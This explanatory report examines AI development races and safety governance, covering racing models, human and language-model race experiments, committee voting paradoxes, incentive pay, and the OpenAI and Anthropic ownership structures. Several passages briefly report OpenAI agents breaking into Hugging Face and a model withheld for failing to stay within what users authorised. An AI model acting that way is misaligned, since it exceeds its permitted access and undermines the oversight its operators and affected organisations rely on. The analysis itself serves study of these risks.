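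Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each cause of racing contributes. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. In the model, slower progress gives safety research more time, and a catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of every developer.

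| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

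The common rule sets the same research share for every developer, at the level that maximises their joint profits. Even this rule does not account for losses to the public.

Gan explains the difference by comparing how much another month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just covers the cost of getting the profits later. A racing developer requires a reduction of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 cover the delayed profits, and another 0.5 come from the hazard externality, since each of the three developers bears only a third of the danger its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the hope of taking the commercial lead from a rival.

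The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If the hazard externality is removed first, removing the contest closes only 39%, and the average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to every private benefit of speed.

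These numbers depend on assumptions rather than measurements. Gan borrowed the 75% risk and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then set the contest's strength to whatever would produce that level of spending. The contest was bound to look powerful, because it had to explain whatever the other causes could not. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below a risk of about 12%, no strength of contest makes three developers settle on spending half their computing power on capability research. The more robust finding is that neither cause produces very fast racing by itself.

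Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every developer publishes each capability finding immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and all of them slow down to the pace of the common rule. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, two level teams that know each other's capability take no precautions, because their lead is zero. The results differ because level teams in the older model can still get ahead by cutting corners, whereas Gan's developers immediately share whatever they gain from doing so. Real open releases are somewhere in between, since companies publish late and keep some research private.

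In this model, the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because developers would use some of the added safety to race faster. Under a common rule, the same share would lower the risk to 4%.

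### Races with people and language models

Models predict what calculating firms would do, but they don't show how people behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired about 340 people and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players never knew which round would be the last.

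Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, later repeated the game with language models and set out its payoffs in full. An unsafe choice earned more than a safe one in every round, 2.4 instead of 1.0 against a safe rival and 2.0 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the two split if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

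Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference in how safely people played between the groups with a maximum risk of 60% and 90%, although they had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher. People's general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. People often chose the unsafe option even in the 90% group, and across all groups they made unsafe choices 56% of the time in the first five rounds.

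The experiment's rules may explain much of this. A race lasts nine rounds on average. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe choice in a race of that length is enough to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. That choice carries a ninth of the maximum chance of a setback, or 10% in the most dangerous group and about 7% in the middle one. Taking a 10% risk to double one's prize is a good bet. Because a little unsafe play carried so little risk, the experiment offers only weak evidence that people ignore danger.

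After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han searched the data for other patterns and found, most clearly, that people copied each other. In the fullest version of their analysis, an unsafe move by a rival raised a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by roughly 80%. People who began with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them. This behaviour fits a stag hunt, where trust matters, better than a prisoner's dilemma.

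The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to play unsafe, the idea behind the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to play unsafe. But this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and among players who had just played unsafe themselves, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The evidence would be much more convincing if researchers predicted these patterns in advance and then found them in a new experiment.

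In the first five rounds, language models differed widely in how often they chose the unsafe option. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. An instruction describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks could outweigh these differences. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points from the most cautious description to the boldest, depending on the model.

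The models may not have understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22% of the time. This model was not among those compared with people, and stronger models may do much better. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. Contrary to a simple version of the fragmentation argument, unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs changed with that number too, so this is a poor test.

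In both experiments, a setback hurt only the winner, rather than everyone. The results provide some evidence of how people and models respond to a rival, but little evidence of whether a company would risk a global disaster.

### When winning might be fatal

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues that people are too quick to call AI an arms race, and compares three games. In an ordinary arms race, a side loses 1 by building weapons but takes 10 from the other if it builds alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. In a suicide race, both sides lose everything if either builds, so neither has a reason to build. The third game combines the two. If one or both sides build, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the ordinary arms race.

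| | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds off** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A should hold off if B does, because 0 is better than −1, and build if B builds, because −6 is better than −10. The chance of killing the winner has therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

If the probability of destruction is *q*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*q*, which is negative once *q* is above 45%. Below that, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is this high because in Grace's numbers, which she says are made up, destruction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If destruction is eight times as bad as that, building alone is no longer worthwhile at a probability of 10%, which is the median researcher's estimate and the bottom of Amodei's range. Executives who hold such views and count extinction as much worse than losing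 to a competitor are not in a prisoner's dilemma, given their own beliefs.

It is still an equilibrium for both sides to build, however. If one side expects its rival to build anyway, it faces the same chance of destruction whether or not it builds, and if it holds off, it loses if the world survives. In Grace's game this is true up to a destruction probability of 90%, however bad destruction is. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model are in much the same position, racing at a loss because others are racing. Grace's argument therefore does not show that racing is irrational for a developer that distrusts its rivals, but it does give the developer strong reason to find out whether they would stop if it did. It also shows that a claim to be trapped by incentives needs evidence about what those rivals want.

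Racing to beat a less careful rival is harder to justify if a second builder adds to the danger. Writing in TIME in 2023, Grace compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person sprints because somebody less careful might do so first. Each extra sprinter makes the ice more likely to break. Developers face the same problem if racing leaves all of them less time for safety.

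One of Grace's models shows that a rival's speed is not always a reason to move faster. It assumes that the rival puts everything into speed, and that misaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. A player who moves entirely from speed to safety gives up a 50% chance of finishing first, but should still work only on safety, because half of the safety work also protects the rival's AI. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace warns that the models are flawed and sensitive to their assumptions.

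Many companies are clearly racing, but *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that people can race without having good reason to. For example, cities might hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If AI developers are in that position, better information about the danger could slow them down even if the prize stayed the same.

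There is some precedent for restraint under competition. Grace points out that countries barely pursue human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although she thinks these techniques would make them more competitive and no explicit agreement between them forbids it. The comparison with AI is not very close, because those techniques would take decades to bring benefits, whereas AI already brings in large revenues. A developer's staff and investors may also gain money and fame from winning, which the public would not share, so a race can appeal to them even if it is not worth the risk for everyone else.

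### Racing to the top

Amodei has argued that competition can also raise safety standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". If customers prefer AI they can trust, and good researchers prefer to work for careful companies, a developer that improves its safety gains an advantage and its rivals have to improve theirs too.

A small change to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows how strong this effect has to be. In the original model, each unit of safety reduces a team's progress by one unit. Suppose a reputation for care recovers half of that lost progress by attracting better staff and more customers. The winner's safety in the earlier example then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If reputation recovers 80% of the lost progress, the winner's safety rises to 1, or complete safety. A race to the top can therefore happen even if reputation does not recover all the lost progress, though it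 has to recover most of it when the race is tight and the rivals dislike each other.

Customers can reward only the kind of safety they notice. A business will soon stop using an AI agent that deletes its files or invents figures, so competition should improve reliability. Customers will find it much harder to tell whether a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. Researchers can judge this better, but they mainly see their own employer's work. The race to the top should therefore be weakest for the loss-of-control risks that worry Amodei most.

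Whether rivals follow a careful company is also uncertain. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all can end up better off. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of three racing developers almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. If a developer cuts its research only slightly, rivals slow down a little when the prize is large compared with the rest of a developer's value, but speed up when it is small.

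The four highest-graded companies in the *AI Safety Index* all publish safety frameworks, as one would expect if developers copied each other's good practices, but all four have retreated from their pledges to pause. A developer gives up little by publishing a framework but could lose its lead by pausing.

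## How a divided organisation reaches decisions

A developer with no rivals would still have to turn the views of many people into one decision. Insiders' estimates of the danger from AI differ by several orders of magnitude, and some ways of combining them lead to choices that few or no members support. This can happen even if everyone is honest and wants the best for the world.

### Majorities that contradict each other

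Suppose a committee of three has to decide whether to release a model. All three agree that they should delay it only if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate.

| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Delay the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ben** | Yes | No | No |
| **Chloe** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

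A group whose members all reason soundly can vote to release a model even though a majority thinks the model is dangerous and a majority thinks the safeguards are inadequate. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one judge believes both and so would hold the defendant liable.

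The split can be an ordinary one. If 60% of a large staff think a model is dangerous, 60% think its safeguards are inadequate, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% hold both. For a majority to hold both, about 71% of staff would need to hold each one.

The committee could instead vote on the two questions and let the answers decide, which would lead it to delay. But this method can produce a decision that nobody wants. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities think that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each worker rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose giving up the rise. A release checklist can fail in the same way. If release requires good test results, strong safeguards and working monitoring, and each of three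 committee members doubts a different item, every item passes by two votes to one. The company then releases a model that all three members wanted to hold back.

List and Pettit prove that no voting procedure fully solves this problem. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge two separate claims and whether both are true. It assumes that each person's judgments are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. No procedure can guarantee the same for the group if it also accepts every possible mix of individual views, gives every member equal weight, and decides every claim by the same rule, using only the votes on that claim.

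The release committee shows why. Exactly two members believe each of three claims: that the model is dangerous, that the safeguards are inadequate, and that these are not both true. A procedure that treats all members equally and all claims equally must therefore accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them all is contradictory, and so is rejecting them all, because rejecting the third claim implies that the first two are true.

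An organisation can avoid incoherent decisions only by giving something up. It can encourage discussion until its members' views line up on a single scale, so that the person in the middle is on the winning side of every vote. Discussion may not achieve this when members worry about different things, as Ben and Chloe do. The organisation can also give one person or a small group the final say. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does roughly this. A Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. Leaders with coherent views can then make coherent decisions, but these may no longer reflect what most staff believe.

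Another option is to decide some questions first and let those answers limit later decisions. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) includes such a rule, which let the company deploy a model only if its risk rating after safeguards was "medium" or lower. This works if people agree on which questions to decide first. But someone who is already sure a model is safe to release may conclude that a high rating must be wrong.

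The organisation can also leave questions open unless a large enough majority agrees. To rule out contradictions among three claims, it must require more than two thirds of members to support a claim before accepting it, which in a committee of three means everyone. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then reach no verdict, and the outcome would depend on the default. If the launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it, the model would be released because they could not agree.

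List and Pettit also consider accepting contradictory judgments, or refusing to draw conclusions from them, but think neither could guide a group's actions. Companies may still be able to tolerate contradictions when different departments hold the conflicting views.

### Goals taken one at a time

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes a large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others who want different things. These groups bargain over the firm's goals without fully resolving their conflicts. Each department works on its own part of a problem, and the firm tries to meet each goal well enough rather than as well as possible. It attends to its goals one after another. A manufacturer that wants both steady production and satisfied customers may put steady production first for a while, then turn to customers when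 they complain, without ever deciding which matters more.

Taking goals in turn is often sensible because managers cannot think about everything at once and can usually return to what they neglected. It is much less suitable when a neglected goal is preventing an irreversible accident. The research behind the idea was also limited for decades. Hu (2012) observed in *A Behavioral Perspective on Attention Allocation Among Multiple Goals* that empirical studies of how firms divide their attention had covered no more than two goals.

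OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 fits the theory well. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models rigorously, and it had created a preparedness team to look for catastrophic risks. GPT-4o was its first big chance to use the team's new procedure. But OpenAI's leaders set a launch date and invited employees to a party before testing began, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal. When a launch date is fixed, any delay in training leaves less time for testing. The team fitted its tests into a single week, and three people familiar with the matter said some safety staff had felt pressed to hurry.

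A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". The team had practised beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that, if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. More than 100 outside testers had also had access to versions of the model for several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

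These precautions weaken the charge of recklessness. Employees expected the model to pass, and those who spoke to the Post complained about the process rather than about a danger that the tests had missed. The fallback plan was a good way to keep the date without committing OpenAI to an untested model. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which was responsible for judging the evidence, that it too would have little time to study the results. OpenAI put the launch first and promised to allow more time for safety in future, which fits Cyert and March's account of organisations attending to conflicting goals one at a time.

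Testing apparently did not get much longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave evaluators less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The comparison is rough because, as with GPT-4o, a short final evaluation may follow months of work on earlier versions. A former employee told the publication Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. This is one person's account, but it is what you would expect if each department handled its own part of the problem.

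The same conflict came up in 2026. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a New York Times investigation republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and acknowledged that its security practices needed to evolve faster.

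After the break-in, safety got more attention. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less "lazy" than earlier ones but not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain describing a trade-off between the two goals. A company that always put speed first would probably have released the model.

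The conflict remained unresolved. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). That week chief executive Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs (The Business Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

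One remedy is to require a minimum testing period, rather than testing for whatever time is left before a launch. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then wait at least 10 days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using it internally for anything except safety tests. An auditor could allow exceptions in emergencies. Managers could no longer shorten testing to meet a launch date, though the rule would not guarantee that the tests were good.

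### Bargains that nobody chose

Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The political scientist Graham Allison illustrated this with the American decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles there. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) explains the decision in three ways.

The first model treats the government as a single rational person who faced a threat, compared the options and chose a blockade because it showed resolve with less risk of war than an air strike. The second treats the government as a collection of large organisations whose routines limit what leaders can choose and shape how their orders are carried out. For example, the air force could not promise that a strike would destroy every missile, so leaders could not count on the clean strike that some advisers wanted.

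In the third model, officials with different jobs, interests and information bargain with one another, and policy is the result. Allison argues that nobody chooses this result as a solution to the problem. He attributes it to "compromise, coalition, competition, and confusion" (quoted on adambrown.info).

An invented case shows how such a result can be worse for everyone. Three ministries are drafting a rule on dangerous AI, and each wants an exemption for its own projects. A ministry gains 2 from its own exemption and loses 1.5 from each exemption another ministry gets. If all three insist, each gains 2 and loses 3, which leaves it 1 worse off than if there were no exemptions. But a ministry that drops its demand alone loses another 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it leads the government to adopt a weak rule that no minister would have chosen.

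All three models can also explain the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI may have judged that a week of tests was enough for a system it expected to be safe. Its new testing procedure may have run as planned, on a schedule built around the launch. Or the outcome may have been a bargain in which leaders kept their launch date and the safety team got a fallback plan and a promise of more time.

This flexibility is a weakness, because a set of models that can explain any outcome is hard to prove wrong. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticise the bargaining model for including so many factors that it is unclear which ones matter, and for neglecting hierarchy. Presidents appoint many of the other bargainers and can overrule them, and the same is true of most chief executives. When a leader hears the arguments and makes a deliberate choice, it would be wrong to excuse the result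 as something nobody chose.

The models differ on what would change a decision. If the organisation acts like a rational person, new evidence should be enough, but if it decides by bargaining, it matters who takes part and how much power they have. OpenAI's change of course in September 2026 followed new evidence about its AI models, which favours the rational model. However, employees had warned about monitoring months earlier, and only a public break-in gave their argument enough weight.

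### The most optimistic actor decides

Somebody can usually object to a bargain, but when several people or organisations can each act alone, nobody can stop the most optimistic one. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too many harmful actions even if all the actors care only about the common good.

Suppose five developers have each trained a similar model and are considering whether to publish its weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run it. Publication would be harmful, and once one developer publishes, the others' caution no longer helps. Each developer independently has a 10% chance of misjudging the release as safe and publishing it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. That chance rises to 65% with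 ten developers and 88% with twenty.

The idea comes from auctions, where the winner is the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that winning is a sign that one may have paid too much. Similarly, a developer that is alone in wanting to publish should suspect that it has made a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires in an example where actions are as likely to be good as bad and the actors' errors are about as large as the real differences between actions. If there is only one actor, it should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With two actors, the estimate should exceed about half the size of a typical error, and with four it should exceed the full size of a typical error.

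The unilateralist's curse can occur even when nobody is racing or acting selfishly. In 1859 an Australian landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors should share what they know and, if they still disagree, hold a majority vote and accept the result. In the example of the five developers, a majority would vote to publish only if at least three misjudged the danger, and the chance of that is under 1%. American microbiologists showed similar restraint in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following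 February.

Conformity also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but they add that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that past societies often discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this.

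Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different actions. Leaking a document may do lasting harm, but it usually exposes a decision to more scrutiny, whereas publishing a dangerous model's weights removes the chance to decide again. A rule against unilateral action should therefore be strictest for acts that others cannot undo. Such a rule gives a company little reason to silence employees who warn about those acts.

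Vetoes create the opposite problem. If five people can each block a release, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging a safe model as dangerous, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is also 41%. So an organisation cannot solve the problem simply by letting its most worried member decide.

### When averaging is reasonable

An organisation that overrules its most worried members may be acting rationally. Its members disagree honestly, nobody knows who is right, and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out when the organisation combines their views. On this defence, a company that releases a model over the objections of a frightened minority is not misaligned, as long as it has counted that minority's views fairly.

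The defence is strongest when errors are independent and the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. The table shows what happens if five people vote on a release and each is right 90% of the time.

| Votes needed to release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

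A vote for release is nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous, and a vote against cancels one in favour. If safe and dangerous models were equally common beforehand, a three-to-two vote for release leaves odds of 9 to 1 that the model is safe. Those odds justify release if wrongly releasing a model does less than nine times as much harm as wrongly blocking one. If it does more, the committee should require four votes, which leave odds of 729 to 1, and if it does more than 729 times as much harm, all five. These thresholds rise in proportion if dangerous models are rare, so the case for a simple majority is stronger for most ordinary products than for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

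The protection also depends on the five people judging independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, and it has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, the chance of a bad release is 10% no matter how many votes the committee requires.

A majority can vote for a release that the average of the voters' risk estimates would rule out. Suppose five executives put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 25%, and all agree that a release is worthwhile only below 2%. Three of them vote for release. But the average of their estimates is about 7%, so a company that gave each view equal weight should wait. The vote doesn't record how worried the minority is, which matters because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the minority is right. Averaging is also flawed, because one executive who says 99% can raise the average to about 20% even if the other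 four say 0.1%. Before relying on either method, a company should find out why the estimates differ so much.

When harm is irreversible, averaging can lead to a bad decision even if the average is correct. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 1 if it is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, and that the company's fair average estimate of the chance of danger is 5%. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 − 0.5, or 0.45 on average, which is better than never releasing it, but the real alternative is often to release later with better information. If three more months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous but reduce the value of release by 0.1, waiting is worth 0.95 − 0.1, or 0.85. If the company could instead withdraw a dangerous model quickly and limit the loss to 1, releasing it now would be worth 0.90 and waiting would be a mistake. Real tests rarely give a certain answer, so the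 case for waiting also depends on how much they can reveal.

Averaging also fails when the weights are skewed. Suppose the staff responsible for a launch put the chance of disaster at 1%, the safety staff put it at 20%, and the company will release only if the average is below 5%. With equal weights the average is 10.5% and the company waits. If the launch staff get 80% of the weight, the average is 4.8% and the company goes ahead, although neither group has changed its estimate.

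Such skew can arise without anyone intending it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to take an action leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would leave out many such people, along with the public. Inside a company, how much each view counts depends largely on who can hire, fire and fund the people making the decision.

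## How investors, pay and ownership weigh on safety decisions

The people who hire, fire and fund an AI developer's leaders can reward them only for what they can observe. They can easily observe revenue, benchmark scores and launch dates, but when no catastrophe happens, they cannot tell whether an extra month of testing prevented one.

### Rewards for what can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only an imperfect measure of each. A stronger reward for one task makes the employee work harder on it, but it can also draw effort away from the others, because time spent on them could have earned the reward. If the employer cannot measure one of those other tasks at all, it cannot restore the balance by rewarding that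 task too.

Suppose a manager has ten weeks before a launch. Each week spent on new features earns the company $4.5 million. The first week of safety testing avoids an expected loss of $8 million, the second $7 million, the third $6 million, and so on. The manager values each $1 million of benefit to the company as much as $10,000 of personal income. Nobody can measure the avoided losses, so the company can pay a bonus only on revenue from features.

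| Bonus on feature revenue | Weeks of testing | Feature revenue | Losses avoided | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | $27m | $26m | $53m |
| 0.5% | 2 | $36m | $15m | $51m |
| 1% | 0 | $45m | $0 | $45m |

Without a bonus, the manager stops testing after four weeks, because a fifth week would avoid a loss of only $4 million. With a 1% bonus, a week spent on features is worth $90,000 to the manager, while even the first week of testing is worth only $80,000, so the manager does no testing. Revenue rises by two thirds, but the total benefit falls. An investor who sees only the revenue would conclude that the bonus worked.

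Good evidence supports the basic effect. Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka tested it on 126 workers in Chinese factories and reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018) that a bonus for quantity led workers to produce more, but at lower quality. However, factory managers can inspect products for faults afterwards, while a small change in the risk of catastrophe is much harder to check.

Holmström and Milgrom show that a flat salary can be the best contract when an important task is hard to measure, even though a bonus would bring more effort. An employer can also split the work so the people who test a product earn nothing extra from its launch. AI developers have separate safety teams, but they commonly pay staff partly in shares, which gives safety staff a stake in launches too.

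Shares are still better than a launch bonus in one respect. Their price falls if an accident damages the company, which gives staff a reason to prevent leaks and costly failures. But a share cannot lose more than its whole value, so it gives its owner no more reason to prevent a wider disaster than to prevent an accident that only bankrupts the company.

### OpenAI's board loses control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and its main duty was to the mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not to investors. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. Microsoft had no seat on the board, although Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* puts its investment since 2019 at $13 billion.

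On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft had almost no warning. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back, but on Sunday night it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

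On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 signed it, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss him. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new three-member board, which kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

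OpenAI's board kept its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it reversed his dismissal because it needed employees who could leave. Microsoft made their threat to leave credible, since it had offered them jobs, already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no staff.

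Money probably influenced the employees' letter threatening to move to Microsoft. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But staff had other reasons to sign. The directors had given them very little explanation, many trusted Altman, and some feared that the company would collapse. Moving to Microsoft would also have endangered the value of their shares, though they may have made the threat without expecting to carry it out. Nobody can tell from the signatures how much each motive mattered.

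The crisis at OpenAI is also a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous product. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the crisis and found a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the board did not dismiss him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. A board with clear evidence that a model was dangerous might have kept the support of more staff.

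### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The subsidiary's nonprofit parent would have given up control. Investors had considerable leverage over the restructuring. SoftBank, for example, could withhold part of a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

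The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, had leverage too. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under the agreement with Delaware, directors deciding on safety and security must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

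On paper, the new structure protects safety decisions better than an ordinary public benefit corporation does. But nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company when it began, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. Investors also got rid of the cap on their returns. Once an investor had reached the cap, further profits would have brought them nothing, but now investors have a reason to favour speed however large the profits become.

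Investors and public officials therefore both influenced the outcome. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, but the statute of limitations barred the lawsuit (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*).

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on and listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. It has five classes of shares, which separate control from profit. The table draws on the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share offering, and on Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

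| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders jointly | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

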